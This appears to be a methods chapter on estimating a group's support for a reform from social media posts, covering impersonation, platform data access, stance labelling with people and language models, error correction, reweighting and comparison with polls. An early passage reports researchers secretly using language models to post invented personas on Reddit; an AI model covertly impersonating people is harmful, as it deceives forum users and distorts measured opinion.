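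Some opponents pretend to belong to the affected group. In 2014, users of the forum 4chan posed as Black feminists on Twitter and called for an end to Father's Day, until Shafiqah Hudson and other Black women exposed them with the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing. Before the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Black American activists through accounts such as "Blacktivist". A search for self-described Black users would have included both sets of accounts.

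Language models have made impersonation much easier. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers connected with the University of Zurich secretly used language models to post more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit debating forum. One invented author was a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Such comments read like ordinary posts, so they are hard to identify from their wording alone.

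Researchers can screen for bots (automated accounts) by checking when an account was created, how fast it posts, whether it repeats other accounts' text and whether it ever discusses anything besides the reform. But a frightened member of the affected group who opens a new pseudonymous account to write about one subject looks suspicious by the same measures. A strict filter may therefore remove the people with most to lose from speaking. Researchers should report the estimate with and without the doubtful accounts.

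### Counting people instead of posts

Suppose 100 members of an affected group write about a reform. Ten activists write 50 posts each in favour, and the other 90 write one post each, 30 in favour and 60 against. About 90% of the posts support the reform, but only 40% of the authors do. To estimate the group's support, researchers therefore have to count people rather than posts.

The difference is large in real data too. Joseph and colleagues collected 485,906 tweets about Trump from 3,323 people, an average of 146 each. To choose tweets to label, they grouped people by stance and by how much they tweeted, then took one tweet from each person selected for a given subject. Koyama and colleagues counted Reddit posts, and found 2.6 against data centres for every one in favour. The posts against them also drew 8.5 times as many comments. These figures measure the volume of argument, and a few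 prolific opponents could account for much of it.

Researchers need to set rules for counting people in advance. They could count a person who has changed sides under their latest view or the view they held on the date of the reference survey. They also need a rule for shares and reposts, since people sometimes share what they dislike. Several accounts run by one person should count once, although researchers can rarely identify all such accounts.

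### What the platforms allow

Researchers usually collect posts through an API, which lets one program request data from another. Twitter withdrew free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In September 2026 a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

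X now sells data by the item instead of through fixed plans at $200 and $5,000 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). In August 2026 each post cost $0.005 and each user record $0.010, according to Czuryszkiewicz (2026), so 100,000 posts would cost $500. X caps these purchases at 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000, and anyone who needs more is directed to an enterprise plan. X's developer policy has also long barred users of its data from inferring an individual's ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, which rules out some of the methods above.

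Other platforms differ in how much access they give researchers. Koyama and colleagues obtained their posts through Reddit's official API. Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, was designed to make its public posts available as an open stream. Meta replaced CrowdTangle with a Content Library for approved academic and non-profit researchers, and in 2023 TikTok introduced a research API that also requires an application. Terms change often, so researchers should check them before designing a study.

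In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives researchers legal rights to data from the largest platforms. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes two routes, both open in principle to people outside the EU. One covers public posts, and researchers apply for it directly to the platform, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In that route's first year, applicants faced inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data. The Commission added Reddit to the list of very large platforms in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

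The other route gives "vetted" researchers access to non-public data. According to the European Commission (2025), they must belong to a research institution, publish their results free of charge and study "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights. A study of online abuse against Deaf people would meet the last requirement more easily than a study of what Deaf people think of a reform. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that nobody had yet obtained any data.

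The Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules and then approved the company's plan to comply, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported in July. The United States has since joined the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Testing the sample

Before reading the posts for opinions, the researcher should compare their authors with a census or survey of the group on age, education, region and language. If people over 60 make up 30% of the group but 6% of the authors, the sample has a fifth as many older people as it should. If it has no older members who speak only Spanish, later adjustment can't recover their views. Profiles seldom give these details, so the best sources are what authors volunteer about themselves or a short questionnaire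 sent to a random selection of them, where contacting them is safe.

The surveys that Törnberg used exclude noncitizens, so they would be a poor benchmark for a sample of all Hispanic adults.

A sample can match the group on all four characteristics and still misrepresent its opinion. The demographics of the major platforms changed little between 2020 and 2024. Over the same period, Törnberg estimates that political posting on Twitter went from a Democratic lead of about 45 percentage points to a small Republican lead, even though slightly more of the platform's users were still Democrats. The comparison should therefore include at least one opinion or past vote that the reference survey also measured. If the people who posted differ sharply from the group on that measure, their views on the reform probably differ too.

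## Deciding what stance a text expresses

After collecting posts by members of the affected group, a researcher works out where each author stands on the reform. This task is called stance detection, and it requires both a text and a target, which here is the stated proposal. Each text receives one of four labels: the author is for the proposal, against it or neutral towards it, or the text gives no evidence either way.

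Neutral texts are easy to confuse with texts that give no evidence of a stance. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label more than 4,000 tweets on subjects such as feminism and the legalisation of abortion. They told these annotators to choose "neutral" only if something in the tweet suggested neutrality. Fewer than 1% of the tweets qualified, so the team merged "neutral" with "no clue". Merging them is reasonable for testing software but not for estimating a group's opinion, because a neutral author has a view that should be counted, while an author who gives no evidence is more like a survey respondent who skipped the question.

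The wording of the target also matters. A tweet insisting that pregnant women have rights counts as "for" if the target is legal abortion and "against" if it is the pro-life movement. A text can express a stance on a target without mentioning it. About two thirds of the tweets on abortion contained none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

### Mood and stance

Sentiment, the positive or negative mood of a text, is a poor guide to its stance. Suppose a proposal would require hospitals to provide a sign language interpreter for every Deaf patient who asks for one. These invented posts show how mood and stance can differ.

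| Post | Mood | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| "Three hours in A&E and my nine-year-old had to tell me what the doctor said. Disgraceful. Why isn't there a law?" | Angry | For |
| "My sister signs for me at every appointment and she's wonderful. I'd hate a law that put a stranger in the room." | Warm | Against |
| "I can see why people want this law and why others don't. I really am in two minds." | Mixed | Neutral |
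| "Our hospital spent £90,000 on interpreters last year and the waiting list keeps growing." | Worried | No evidence |
| "Does anyone know a good interpreter in Leeds for Tuesday?" | Flat | No evidence |

The post about the £90,000 is the most likely to mislead. Its author may oppose the law, but people often complain about the cost of things they want, so the author could equally be a Deaf patient who wants more money for interpreters or a supporter who thinks agencies overcharge.

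Many older programs measure mood by adding up scores from a word list. In an example from *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025), "good" is worth 0.7 and a preceding "very" multiplies that by 1.15. Such a program would give the angry post above a negative score, and a researcher who equated negative with "against" would count a supporter as an opponent.

Mohammad and colleagues tested how much this matters by having people label the same tweets for mood. They then calculated how well a program would do if it knew every mood label and converted moods to stances by whichever rule worked best for each subject. It scored 57 out of 100 on F1, a measure explained below, while always guessing the most common stance on each subject scored 65. When they averaged the scores for each subject, the program beat guessing by 53 to 40, so mood carries some information about stance. On abortion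 it barely helped, at 41 against 40. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) reached the same conclusion with a second collection of posts labelled for both mood and stance.

### Writing a codebook and labelling by hand

Annotators need a codebook, a document that states the target, defines the labels and gives rules for difficult cases. For the interpreter law, it would have to cover complaints about cost, support with conditions ("only if the government pays"), attacks on the campaign's leaders, and opposition from people who want a stronger law. People in the last group oppose this proposal but share its goal, so it is useful to note that separately beside their label.

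Some published rules for labelling stance don't suit estimates of what a group thinks. Mohammad and colleagues counted a tweet as support if it echoed someone else's favourable view, such as one in a news story, even when nobody could tell what the tweeter thought. "No evidence" is a safer label for a post shared without comment. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study whose annotators labelled prompts for language models, has a more useful checklist. Under it, annotators keep the writer's stance separate from what the writer is trying to do, and use "neutral" or "unclear" where those apply instead of forcing a fit. For example, "What will this law cost?" may be an objection or a request for information.

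At least two people should label each text independently, and some of the annotators should belong to the affected group. The best evidence for this concerns emotions rather than stances. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside readers' labels with the writers' own and found that outsiders often misread the writers' emotions. Readers who were demographically similar to the writer did better. Language models also mislabelled emotions, and including the writer's traits in the prompt improved their labels only slightly. Deaf annotators might similarly recognise that a post about "another day of lip-reading bingo" is about a missing interpreter. But group members may also have a stake in the reform, and could read support into posts by people they know to be allies. The researcher should therefore compare group members' labels with outsiders' and discuss the disagreements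 instead of settling them by majority vote.

Annotators will still disagree about the stance of some texts. *Mawqif-XT* (2026) is a benchmark (a shared set of labelled texts for comparing programs) of Arabic tweets labelled separately for stance, sentiment and sarcasm. All three annotators agreed on the stance of 63% of the tweets, and at least two agreed on 96%. If three people chose among three labels at random, at least two would agree 78% of the time, so the 96% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

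Texts that annotators disagree about should stay in the sample, with a record of how much the annotators disagreed. Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight people label each tweet and set aside the 28% on which fewer than 60% agreed. This gave them cleaner data for testing programs, but doing the same when estimating a group's opinion could remove more of one side than the other, especially if opponents use irony or coded words.

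### Having a language model apply the rules

People can label a few hundred posts, but a collection may contain a hundred thousand. The usual solution is to give a language model the target, the codebook and one post at a time. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) used a typical short prompt that defined stance, supplied the target and the post, and told the model to reply with one word, FAVOR or AGAINST. With only those two options, the model has to assign a stance on the law even to the person looking for an interpreter in Leeds. A prompt for estimating opinion should offer all four labels and state the rule on complaints about cost.

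*Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025) tested adding worked examples to a bare instruction, using company filings and transcripts of calls with investors. One example usually helped, but five or ten brought little further improvement. Griswold and colleagues compared elaborate prompts with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on hand-labelled examples. On tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, elaborate prompts beat simple ones, but fine-tuning on tweets about the same candidate beat both. Fine-tuning's advantage was greatest when a tweet mentioned both men. The prompted models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, so the gap may be smaller now.

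The researcher should divide the hand-labelled posts into two sets before writing the prompt, one for trying out wordings and finding mistakes, and a held-out set for a single test at the end. Anyone who keeps adjusting the prompt until it does well on the held-out posts no longer knows how it will perform on new ones. The researcher should also record the model's version and save its answers, because Griswold and colleagues saw slight changes between runs even at the setting that minimises randomness.

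### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the held-out set contains 200 posts about the interpreter law. This table uses invented numbers to compare the annotators' labels with the model's, and combines "neutral" and "no evidence" as "neither".

| Annotators' label | Model: for | Model: against | Model: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 35 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Against | 2 | 64 | 14 | 80 |
| Neither | 3 | 27 | 40 | 70 |
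| Total | 40 | 96 | 64 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the model's labels of one kind that are correct. The model labelled 40 posts "for" and was right about 35, so its precision on that label is 35/40, or 87.5%. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model found, which is 35 out of 50, or 70%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 0.78 for the label "for". For "against", precision is 64/96 (67%), recall is 64/80 (80%) and F1 is 0.73. Stance studies often report the average of these two F1 scores, which is 0.75 here, or 75 out of 100.

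The model seriously underestimates support for the law, even though its average F1 score of 0.75 would be respectable in a competition. The annotators judged that 50 of the 130 posts that take a side support the law, or 38%, while the model's labels give 40 of 136, or 29%. Most of the gap comes from 27 posts that the model wrongly labelled "against", perhaps because they complained about costs, and from supporters it missed. Mistakes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. A researcher who wants to know the group's opinion should therefore publish the whole table along with the F1 score, which doesn't show the direction of the mistakes.

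### From word patterns to prompted models

The tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled were used in a 2016 contest at SemEval, a series of competitions in which teams try their software on the same language task. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. Nineteen teams received 2,914 labelled tweets on five subjects and had to label another 1,249. The best team scored an average F1 of 67.8. The organisers' own, much simpler program, which learned the short sequences of words and letters that went with each stance, scored 69.0. Always guessing the most common stance on each subject scored 65.2, only 2.6 points below the best team and 3.8 below the organisers' program.

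Programs did worst on indirect evidence. For example, one tweet called Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican race, which suggests that its author disliked Trump. The organisers' program scored 75 on tweets that gave an opinion of the target and 43 on tweets that gave an opinion of something else. Nine teams also attempted a subject for which they had no labelled examples, and the best scored 56.3.

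Later programs started with a model that had already learned general patterns of language, which researchers then trained on labelled examples. Prompted language models need no such examples, which helps when nobody has studied a reform before. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes them as a dominant approach in current research. Some versions generate a discussion of a post between several models, or add background from Wikipedia to clarify what the post refers to. This background helps when a post alludes to a local scandal or a campaigner's nickname, but not when the text contains too little evidence for anyone to judge its stance.

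### How coding rules shape the result

Koyama and colleagues' study of Reddit users' attitudes to data centres shows how much a stance label depends on the codebook. Two engineers read a sample of posts and agreed on three rules. A post that expresses concern about water, electricity, health or financial burdens is "against". A post that reports a community's rejection of a data centre is also "against", but one that reports only statistics has no stance. A post that mentions a benefit or criticises the opposition is "favor".

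The two engineers and four language models each labelled the same 300 posts. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa between the two engineers was 0.786. The best model, DeepSeek v3.1, averaged 0.656 with the engineers, 83% of that figure. It then labelled all 798 posts, classifying 246 as against data centres, 96 as in favour and 456 as having no stance.

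The kappa scores show that the model applied the rules nearly as consistently as the people who wrote them, but not that the rules identify opponents. The first rule treats every worry about resources as opposition, which is the mistake a reader could easily make with the post about the £90,000. When the team grouped the "against" posts by argument, the largest group, with 104 posts, was about resource consumption. The ratio of "against" to "favor" posts would fall from 2.6 to about 2 if half of those posters were worried about water or power but did not oppose data centres, and to about 1.5 if all of them were. The "against" posts also include reports that IBM's chief executive doubted whether spending trillions on AI data centres would pay off, which is a view about profits.

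The "favor" label was even less reliable. When the team looked for themes in the 96 posts with this label, they kept only 12 and discarded the others, which fitted no theme or seemed wrongly labelled. Even those 12 include tips about technology shares and a post by someone who heats their home with a shed full of tiny computers. Neither the tips nor the heating post shows whether its author would accept a data centre nearby.

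The rules make more sense for finding out what people worry about, which was one of the study's aims. For an estimate of support, annotators should record concerns and stance separately. The researcher can then count the posts twice, once treating unexplained worries as opposition and once not, and report both results. If the majority changes, the researcher cannot tell from the posts which side is larger.

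### Checking labels against the authors' own answers

Even perfect agreement between annotators and a model shows only that they read the posts the same way. To check whether they read them correctly, a researcher needs to know what the people who wrote them think. Joseph and colleagues had survey answers from respondents who volunteered their Twitter accounts, which makes theirs the most useful design for estimating opinion from posts.

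The respondents had answered repeated online surveys between April 2020 and February 2021. The team used their answers to sort them into supporters, opponents and neutrals on each of four targets: Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and Covid-19 vaccines. On vaccines, for example, supporters had been vaccinated or were "extremely likely" to be, opponents were "extremely unlikely" to be, and everyone in between counted as neutral. The team included up to 40 people for each combination of stance and Twitter activity on each target, giving a final sample of 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people.

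Five of the researchers labelled the tweets. Two labelled each tweet, and a third settled disagreements. Four of the five did not know how the team had drawn the sample. The labellers had to judge whether each tweet's author was for, against or neutral, making an educated guess if necessary, and say whether they were very, somewhat or not at all confident.

**Agreement between annotators.** The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The values are in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, a set of slides by team member Shugars (2025). When both annotators were very confident, alpha was above 0.9 for all four targets. But neither annotator was very confident for 61% of the lockdown tweets, and alpha for those was 0.40, too low to rely on. One reason was that 6.4%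 of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling. These were mostly from exhausted parents, many of whom supported lockdowns as a health measure, and Shugars points out that fatigue with lockdowns is not necessarily opposition to them.

**Agreement with the survey.** When comparing the annotators' labels with the survey answers, the team left out tweets on which either annotator was not at all confident. The labels were right for nearly everyone whose survey answers were against Trump, for or against lockdowns, for masks or for vaccines. Among respondents who were not neutral, over 90% of those labelled pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown had said the same in the survey.

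Other labels were much less reliable. About 30% of people labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey, as had about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump. These rates come from a sample designed to include plenty of people on each side. Among all respondents, vaccine supporters outnumbered opponents three to one, so a smaller share of pro-vaccine labels would be wrong in a random sample.

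Recall for neutral respondents was close to zero on every target, which is a serious problem because 37% of respondents were neutral on lockdowns and 44% on vaccines. The low recall is partly due to the definition of neutral, which included people "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated, who could reasonably have tweeted in favour. But the annotators also almost never identified neutrality with confidence, and mostly used the label for tweets that revealed nothing. If a group is largely indifferent to a reform, as many Hispanic adults were to "Latinx", labelled posts would probably make its opinion look far more divided than it is.

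The study gives three causes for the mismatches:

- **Timing.** People tended to tweet about a subject months after answering questions on it. Most of the vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, and some came from people who had earlier told the survey they would refuse.
- **Different things measured.** A survey asks everyone at regular intervals, including people who are still making up their minds. People tweet when something happens and they have something to say about it. The lockdown score also averaged answers about four separate restrictions, while a tweet might concern only school closures.
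- **Errors by respondents and annotators.** A respondent may give a careless answer or somebody else's username, and an annotator may misread a tweet. The annotators' labels also differed from the survey consistently in a liberal direction. The team suggests that Twitter's left-leaning user base influenced which views people were willing to express there.

Changes of mind over time cannot fully explain why people's tweets and survey answers disagree. The team compared each person's answers in two waves of the survey. The two answers matched more often than tweets matched survey answers, whatever the gap in time. Some people apparently express one view in public and another in private. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, found similar behaviour when they asked social media users about it directly.

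The tweets are about six years old, and human annotators labeled them. A current language model might spot clues that the annotators missed. But researchers usually judge a model by how well it matches human labels, so a high score would not reveal the gap between those labels and the writers' opinions. That gap may also differ for a moral reform, or in a small group whose members know one another.

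### Later studies that link surveys and posts

Hadler, Klösch and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Survey and Social Media Data*, found a closer match. They surveyed 2,560 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in the summer of 2020 and compared respondents' answers about Covid-19 measures with their tweets. The answers and tweets agreed in 34 of 42 comparisons (81%). However, the figure is very imprecise because only 20 of the respondents whose accounts the team could open had posted about the pandemic.

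The study shows more clearly how those people differed from respondents as a whole. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for the measures averaged 3.09 among all respondents, 3.40 among those whose Twitter accounts the team could open, and 3.63 among those who had tweeted about the pandemic. Researchers can therefore use linked accounts to find labelling errors, but the accounts can still give a distorted picture of the group's opinion. Appel and Haas (2024), in *@Who?*, add that linked studies seldom check whether asking for usernames introduces errors of its own.

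Survey answers can also be wrong. Among Twitter users who told the Pew Research Center that they had not tweeted about politics in the past year, 45% had posted at least one tweet that Pew's software classed as political. Pew's *What Twitter users say versus what they do* suggests that some had forgotten the tweets or had a narrower idea of what counts as politics.

More recent data exist but are hard to obtain. A project at the University of Manchester is working with Twitter accounts linked to surveys from the 2020 and 2024 US elections. According to Smart Data Research UK's *Smart data and political research*, the team is turning the posts into anonymous measures that other researchers could use, such as whether someone posted on a given subject.

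A researcher running a reference survey can collect better evidence at little extra cost by asking respondents who have posted about the reform to pick one of their posts, say what stance they meant it to express, and then answer the survey question. If an annotator's label differs from the author's, the annotator misread the post. If the author's label differs from their survey answer, even a correct reading of the post won't match the survey, so improving the codebook or the model will not fix the mismatch.

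## Turning labelled texts into a share of the group

Suppose a group of 100,000 Deaf people would be affected by the interpreter law, and 10,000 of them have posted about it. A language model reads their posts and labels 64.65% of the authors as supporters. The share of supporters in the whole group could be different for three reasons. The model mislabels some authors, the authors are younger than the group as a whole, and the other 90,000 people have posted nothing about the law. Each problem needs its own correction, and the table gives invented numbers for the first two.

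| | Share of posters | Share of the group | Labelled as supporters | True supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 80% | 30% | 68.5% | 70% |
| 50 and over | 20% | 70% | 49.25% | 35% |
| All posters | 100% | – | 64.65% | 63% |

### Step one: correcting the labels

The researcher doesn't know the last column and has to work it out from the model's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of true supporters whom the model labels as supporters, which is the same as its recall for "for". Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it labels as not supporting. Suppose sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.70. The authors labelled as supporters are then 85% of the true supporters plus 30% of everyone else:

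observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For younger posters, the corrected share is (0.685 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.385/0.55, or 70%. For older posters, it is 0.1925/0.55, or 35%. The model's error rates are the same for both age groups, but it overstates support among older posters by 14 points and slightly understates it among younger ones. This is because a larger share of older posters are non-supporters, whom the model often mislabels as supporters.

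Medical researchers use the same formula to correct for imperfect tests. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, applied it to Covid-19 antibody tests and pointed out that the observed share has to lie between 1 − specificity and sensitivity, which here means between 30% and 85%. If the model labelled only 25% of authors as supporters, the formula would give a true share of −9%, and the researcher would know that the error rates don't fit these posts. Low specificity inflates the observed share most when a view is rare. If only 3% of posters supported the law, this model would label about 32% of all posters as supporters.

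The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the labels are then unrelated to people's opinions. The sum is close to 1 for the neutral share, because the annotators in Joseph and colleagues' study almost never recognised neutral authors.

Error rates can also differ between subgroups. If specificity were 0.60 for older posters, the same labels would imply that 21% of them, rather than 35%, support the law. The researcher should therefore measure the error rates separately for each large subgroup.

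The error rates are themselves estimates. If they come from hand-labelled posts by 100 supporters and 100 other people, sensitivity has a margin of error of about ±7 points and specificity about ±9. Together, these give the 35% estimate for older posters a margin of error of about ±11.5 points. Hand-labelling more posts would reduce that margin, but collecting more posts without labelling them would not.

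### An alternative: relabelling a random subset

Researchers can also correct the labels without calculating sensitivity or specificity. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. Experts label a random subset of the texts, and the researcher uses the differences between their labels and the machine's to correct the machine's total. In its simplest form, with 1 for a supporter and 0 for anyone else, the calculation is

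corrected share = machine's share + average of (expert label − machine label) in the subset.

Suppose experts read the posts of 200 of the 2,000 older posters, chosen at random. They find that the model wrongly labelled 39 people as supporters and missed 11 actual supporters. The average difference is (11 − 39)/200, or −14 points, so the corrected share is 49.25 − 14 = 35.25%. The full method also uses the subset to estimate how much weight to give the machine's labels.

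Every text must have some chance of being selected, and the researcher has to know that chance. The chances can differ, so a researcher could sample older authors' texts at a higher rate and then give each label on those texts less weight. If these conditions hold and the experts label the texts correctly, the method corrects the machine's bias however inaccurate the machine is, though a less accurate machine makes the estimate less precise.

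Egami and colleagues also show that estimates based on machine labels need correcting even when the labels are highly accurate. In a simulation, they estimated how an outcome varied with people's characteristics, using machine labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only 40% of the time.

They then estimated the share of texts in each category in real collections, using 100 expert labels per collection. In one collection, a language model was 77.6% accurate at spotting misinformation, but its uncorrected estimate of the share was off by 9 points on average. The correction removed almost all of that bias. The typical error was then 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 points for the 100 expert labels alone, so adding the model's labels helped about as much as adding 35 expert labels would have. For toxic language,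 where the model was 56.6% accurate, its labels barely reduced the typical error (4.9 points against 5.0).

Newer models would probably help more. But a researcher who wants a single figure for all posters may do nearly as well without machine labels, by having experts read a few hundred authors' posts. Machine labels are more useful for comparing many subgroups or months. A related method, prediction-powered inference, applies the same kind of correction to other predictions, including simulated survey answers.

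Neither way of correcting labels can remove mistakes that the experts themselves make in reading the posts.

### Step two: matching the group's make-up

After the first step, support among posters is 0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 35 = 63%. But people under 50 are only 30% of the group, and poststratification weights each subgroup by its true share:

0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 35 = 45.5%.

Reweighting turned a clear majority for the law into a minority. In this example it mattered far more than the labelling errors, which changed the total by less than 2 points.

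This requires knowing how old the writers are. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) had GPT-3.5 infer the characteristics of Twitter users from their profiles and posts, and compared the results with those of paid human readers. They calculated that, in a sample of 1,000, the model would place about 590 more people in households earning over $100,000 than a human reader would, and classify about 183 more as college graduates. Reweighting by income or education would then give many people the wrong weight. Newer models may be more accurate.

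The researcher also has to choose which characteristics to adjust for. Age alone is rarely enough, but adding region, education and first language soon produces more subgroups than there are posters. Cerina and Duch divided American adults into 117,844 subgroups. Many subgroups will contain no posters, and simple poststratification will estimate support at 100% in a subgroup whose only four posters all support the reform.

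Multilevel regression with poststratification, often shortened to MRP, was designed for this problem. It has two stages:

1. A statistical model estimates how support varies with each characteristic. It pulls estimates based on few people towards those for similar people, so four enthusiastic posters no longer imply 100% support.
2. The researcher uses the model to predict support in every combination, including empty ones, multiplies each prediction by the number of group members with that combination, adds up the results and divides by the size of the group.

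The second stage needs population counts, which a census may not provide for a group such as Deaf signers. A large reference survey can supply approximate counts.

Researchers can estimate the labelling error rates in the same model as the group's share, so that the final margin of error includes uncertainty about those rates. Gelman and Carpenter proposed this for medical tests, but Kuh and colleagues found that it can distort the result. When they analysed 4,799 blood samples from Melbourne, 77 of which had tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies, the estimated infection rate kept falling as they added characteristics to the model. Reweighting could not explain the fall, because the model's prediction for the sample itself fell too. They traced the problem to loose starting assumptions about how much each characteristic mattered. As they added more characteristics, these assumptions distorted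 the model's estimate of the test's specificity, which lowered the estimated infection rate.

The same could happen when a researcher estimates support for an unpopular reform from error-prone labels. As a simple precaution, the researcher can add characteristics to the model one at a time and check the support it predicts among the posters themselves. That prediction should stay close to the figure from step one (63% in the example). If it drifts as characteristics are added, the researcher should not trust the estimate for the group.

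### Step three: people who never post

The 45.5% depends on an assumption about the 90,000 people who have posted nothing about the law. Without it, the posts show only that 6,300 people support the law (63% of 10,000) and 3,700 do not. Support in the whole group could then be anywhere from 6.3%, if none of the silent members support the law, to 96.3%, if all of them do. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of the group that is silent, here 90 percentage points, so neither more posts from the same people nor better labels would narrow it.

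This range narrows to a single figure if we assume that silent members have the same views, on average, as posters with the same characteristics. In the example, 70% of silent younger people and 35% of silent older people would then support the law. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, because if it holds they can ignore how people came to be in the sample. Cerina and Duch say that the validity of their estimates depends crucially on it, and they expect political posts to violate it because people's preferences affect whether they appear in the data. They add a correction, but corrections of that type generally need an outside estimate of how common each preference is, which for an affected group is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

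A very large sample doesn't make the assumption safer. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose, but he won in a landslide. According to *A Bayesian algorithm for sample selection bias correction* (2022), the poll failed because the magazine's readers were unlike the electorate and many of those asked did not reply.

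Researchers can also report a range based on a weaker assumption, for example that support among silent members is within 10 points of support among posters of the same age. Silent members are 90% of the group, so total support would be within 9 points of 45.5%, or between 36.5% and 54.5%. This range is much narrower than 6.3% to 96.3%, but it doesn't show whether most of the group wants the law.

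A survey can test the assumption directly. The researcher asks a random sample of the group whether they support the law and whether they have ever posted about it, then compares posters with non-posters of the same age. If 60% of silent younger people and 30% of silent older people support the law, the estimate for the whole group falls to about 40%. The test needs a fairly large sample, because only about 100 of 1,000 respondents would be posters, and the figure for posters alone would have a margin of error of about ±10 points.

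Anyone who runs such a survey has a direct estimate of support and no longer needs the posts for that. The posts can still help explain people's reasons and may show whether opinion changes after the survey.

A cheaper but partial test is to compare estimates from two platforms. If posters on each platform represent silent people with the same characteristics, the estimates should be similar after correction and reweighting. Li (2026) found in *The Expressed Public* that participation is selective and driven by events, and that platforms from Bluesky to Truth Social behave as distinct publics. A large difference between the two estimates would show that the assumption fails for at least one platform. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it holds, because the same people may stay silent on both.

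### Comparing posts with polls over time

Researchers have compared posts with polls since at least 2010, when O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues analysed a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 in *From Tweets to Polls*. For each day, they took the tweets containing a keyword and divided the number with a positive word by the number with a negative word. They averaged this ratio over 15 days and calculated its correlation with telephone polls, where 1 means the two series rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

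The results varied widely with the keyword and the poll. The ratio for "jobs" correlated at 0.73 with Gallup's measure of economic confidence, and the ratio for "obama" correlated almost equally with the president's approval rating in 2009. But the correlation between the "obama" ratio and support for him in the 2008 election polls was −0.08. Replacing "jobs" with "job" reduced the correlation with economic confidence to 0.10, and "economy" gave 0.07. Gallup's earlier figures predicted its results a month ahead slightly better than the tweets did (0.80 against 0.78).

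Even the high correlations concern only changes over time. A ratio of two positive tweets to one negative tweet can't be converted into the percentage of people who approve of the president. O'Connor and colleagues expected labelling errors to cancel out over many tweets, but noted that they would not if the errors were related to opinion, for example because some groups write in dialects that software handles badly.

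Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, reproduced the relationship with economic confidence for 2008 and 2009 and found that it held until 2011 but disappeared when they added data up to 2014. Many of the "jobs" tweets were advertisements, and others were about Steve Jobs. Neither selecting the relevant tweets nor using better methods of measuring mood restored the relationship. The results also depended heavily on small choices, such as how many days to average over. The team concluded that they had no evidence that the original match was more than chance. A chance match is plausible because confidence made only one large fall and recovery in the original two years, and many unrelated things could have followed the same path.

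Stance labels, which researchers now use more often than mood labels, probably track change better. Under the formula in step one, if the error rates and the mix of posters stay the same, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This factor is 0.55 in the example, so a real rise of 10 points among posters would appear as a rise of 5.5. The direction of the change would be right, but its size and the estimated level would be wrong.

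*The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse* (2025) relies on this reasoning. The language model Llama 3.3 matched human labels on only 66% of 500 posts about vaccines, so the study used the model's labels to judge whether monthly shares were rising or falling, not how large they were. This works only if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes throughout. If opponents of the interpreter law started making jokes that the model mistook for support, and specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.60, labelled support among posters would rise by nearly 4 points without anyone changing their mind. A researcher who tracks opinion for years therefore needs new hand-labelled posts from each period.

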